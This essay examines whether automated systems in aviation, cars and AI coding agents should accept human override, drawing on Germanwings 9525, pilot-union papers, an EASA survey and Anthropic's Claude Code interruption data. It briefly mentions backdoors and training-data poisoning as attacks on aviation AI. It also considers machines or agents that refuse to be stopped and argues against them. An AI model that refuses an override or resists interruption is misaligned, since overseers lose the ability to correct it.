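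The 2007 experiment and its follow-up are weak evidence for letting real cars refuse an override, because the simulated computer never made a mistake. P("U"|S) was zero, so hard protection never blocked a safe maneuver. Detection in practice was far from perfect at the time. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes an attempt to detect distracted drivers from their eye movements. For four drivers, it caught 59% to 88% of cases and gave false alarms in 5% to 17%. Judging whether a lane is clear is a different task, and sensors have improved greatly since 2008, but the example shows how much the ranking depends on a number that these experiments fixed at zero.

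### A pilot who wants to crash

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found that he did so deliberately. During the descent, which lasted about ten minutes, he ignored a terrain warning to pull up. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

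In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, P(BO|warning) was zero, so only a machine that overrode the pilot's commands could have helped. Boeing had patented such a system in 2006 to counter hijackings. Once activated, it would cut off the cockpit controls, run on its own power supply and land the aircraft. Nobody on board could switch it off. After the Germanwings crash, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control organisation, suggested developing technology to let people on the ground take control of an aircraft in an emergency.

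The co-pilot of Flight 9525 used the autopilot to descend, so preventing pilots from switching it off would not have saved the flight. The system would also have to reject dangerous instructions, which is much harder. A rule against descending towards anything but a runway would also block a crew with no working engines, who may have to land in a field or on water.

A remote takeover that the crew could not cancel would also be very attractive to hackers, who could then hijack an aircraft without boarding it. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, lists several ways to attack AI systems, such as corrupting the training data or hiding a backdoor in a component. It includes an override for pilots among the defences.

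Another serious objection is that the new system could develop a fault. A crew may need to cut the power to burning equipment, and the Lufthansa crew whose A321 had frozen vanes recovered by switching off an air data unit. The new system would be useless if a malicious pilot could disable it in the same way, but if nobody could switch it off, an honest crew would have no remedy when it failed.

Deliberate crashes are also so rare that the system would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot deliberately crashes one flight in 100 million and that the system would prevent every such crash. If it wrongly took control on one flight in a million, and one in 100 of those flights crashed as a result, it would cause as many crashes as it prevented.

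Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001, and a pilot inside could deny entry to anyone outside. This protected the crew from hijackers, but it also let the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 lock out the captain and crash the plane in 2015. Within days, EASA recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, though in 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risks. A second person can also be malicious or mistaken, but is much better than a computer at noticing that a colleague is behaving strangely.

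### Pilots, engineers and the right to intervene

ECA and IFALPA want AI on the flight deck to only offer options. The pilot would choose one, or none, and initiate any action. They also want pilots to be able to override any automation that acts on an AI system's output. Another ECA paper, *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport.

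IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) extends the demand to all software that can move the control surfaces or change the thrust, whether or not it uses AI. If such a system malfunctions, pilots should be able to disengage it completely through a simple, intuitive procedure that does not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The 737 MAX failed a similar test of an effective override. Airbus's flight limits would be hard to reconcile with IFALPA's requirement, because a crew can remove them only by switching off other equipment.

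The associations' demand for a right to override is reasonable, given what happened to crews without an effective one, but their demand that a pilot initiate every action is harder to defend. Taken literally, it would stop an AI-based emergency system from landing an aircraft whose only pilot was unconscious. The rule does little harm on today's airliners, where a second pilot can take over, and the associations probably have that situation in mind.

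Airliners may not always have a second pilot. AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative* reports that Christian Scherer, then head of Airbus's airliner business, considered single-pilot flights technologically feasible but said a one-person cockpit might as well have nobody in it, presumably because the aircraft would have to cope if its only pilot couldn't fly. The president of ALPA, a North American pilots' union, called Airbus's plans for smaller crews "a gamble with safety". The union has jobs to protect, but removing the second pilot would also remove the easiest safeguard against a pilot who becomes incapacitated or wants to crash the aircraft.

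Engineers who favour giving machines more authority are mostly thinking of emergencies. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, describes a long dispute in Japan, where a national project on safer cars had required that drivers be able to override an assistance system. Officials worried that drivers would stop paying attention if a car always braked for them, so manufacturers designed emergency braking to soften collisions but not to avoid them. Inagaki doubts that this worry applies to a system that acts only in the last few seconds, because a driver who relied on it would risk death and gain no time to do anything else.

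Others want to remove people from some functions entirely. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy, told The Air Current that automating every task within a function is generally safer because it reduces misunderstandings between people and machines. The usual example is the computer that controls an aircraft engine's fuel flow more consistently than a pilot could. It is a good example because the job is narrow and the pilot still decides how much thrust to ask for.

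The pilots' associations disagree with Inagaki and Sheridan mainly about whether a machine may act without consent, and less about whether a human may then override it. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines should sometimes take control without permission, but they also propose letting the human take it back, as with soft protection. They suggest the same remedy for mistaken automatic braking.

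### What aviation professionals would accept

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) describes an EASA survey in which aviation professionals imagined flying an approach with an AI assistant that estimates whether the landing is likely to fail. If the risk gets too high, the assistant sounds a warning and automatically starts a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away to try again. The pilot can override it.

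Of the 188 people who answered whether they would accept this, 50% leaned towards accepting it, 34% leaned against and 16% had no opinion. Among those who leaned against it, the most common wish was for stronger human oversight, and many worried about who would be accountable. One pointed out that a pilot may have good reasons to continue an approach after the aircraft exceeds a limit.

An override evidently does not persuade everyone. The survey did not include a version without an override, so its results do not measure how much support the override added. The sample is also probably biased in favour of AI, because EASA recruited partly through its own AI community and 76% of the respondents worked directly with AI systems. They answered by January 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

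### Responsibility without the power to intervene

If an operator had no chance to prevent an accident, blaming the operator is unfair and does nothing to prevent the next one. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against holding people responsible just because they had formal authority they had too little time to use. ECA and IFALPA similarly demand that people who answer for an outcome have a matching degree of control over it. They add that unclear liability could tempt people to choose whatever shifts the blame instead of what is safest. For example, a pilot who expected blame for cancelling an automatic landing, but not for leaving it on, might leave it on against their better judgement.

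Respondents to EASA's survey considered an imaginary air traffic centre where a computer detects conflicts and instructs aircraft by itself, while a human controller coordinates the traffic entering and leaving the sector. In the scenario, the computer fails and two aircraft get too close, though nobody is hurt. Respondents picked one party as responsible and one as accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
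|---|---|---|
| air traffic service provider | 34% | 39% |
| designer of the computer | 23% | 13% |
| approval or oversight authority | 16% | 27% |
| manufacturer of the computer | 15% | 15% |
| human controller | 13% | 6% |

The human controller came last on both counts. Some respondents still expected to take the blame in practice, and one wrote, "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". Almost all respondents (98%) wanted rules on accountability.

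Dietrich distinguishes the two words by saying that a machine can perform a task, but only people or organisations can be accountable for it. Emanuilov and Dheu (2021), in *Flying High for AI?*, similarly argue that when the public trusts AI in aviation, it is trusting the institutions that evaluate and approve the AI. Their argument supports the respondents who held the authority accountable. They also call for more work on how to allocate liability, a question EASA's first AI roadmap had left open.

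A fair rule would assign responsibility to the last person who could realistically have prevented the accident. If a machine has no stop control, that is usually someone at the company that designed it or chose to use it. If the computer overrides a working control to enforce a limit, the people who set and approved that limit should be responsible. The operator may still be responsible for an earlier decision, such as flying while ill or switching on the system in weather it could not handle. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics told The Air Current that his company asks what information and capability people need before anyone can hold them accountable. Designers should answer that question before a system enters service, because a court will consider it if there is an accident.

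### Do people use the power to stop a machine?

An override is worth keeping only if people use it. Aviation offers little data on how often they do because emergencies are rare, but people often interrupt software agents. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published figures on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

New users let the agent work without approving its individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. As they gain experience, people seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, so less approval does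 not necessarily mean less oversight.

The interruption rate does not show whether users interrupt at the right moments. Stopping 9% of the agent's stretches of work would be excellent oversight if those were exactly the ones that needed stopping, but if 30% needed it, users would be missing most of the problems. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less help, but the staff may also have been paying less attention.

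On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions are useful, but they cover only the problems the agent detects. The alerts that a Level 3A supervisor depends on have the same limit.

These users also had an easier job than a pilot in a dive. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work lasted more than 40 minutes. Most were far shorter, but a programmer can usually undo a bad change later. The figures are therefore evidence that people will use a stop button when they are awake, interested and under little time pressure, but they provide almost no evidence about emergencies.

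People's reasons for interrupting an agent help show what could be lost if it refused an override. According to Blockchain News, in 32% of interruptions people supplied technical context that the agent lacked, and in 17% they stepped in because it was slow or doing too much. An agent that refused to stop in the first group of cases would have carried on without that context.
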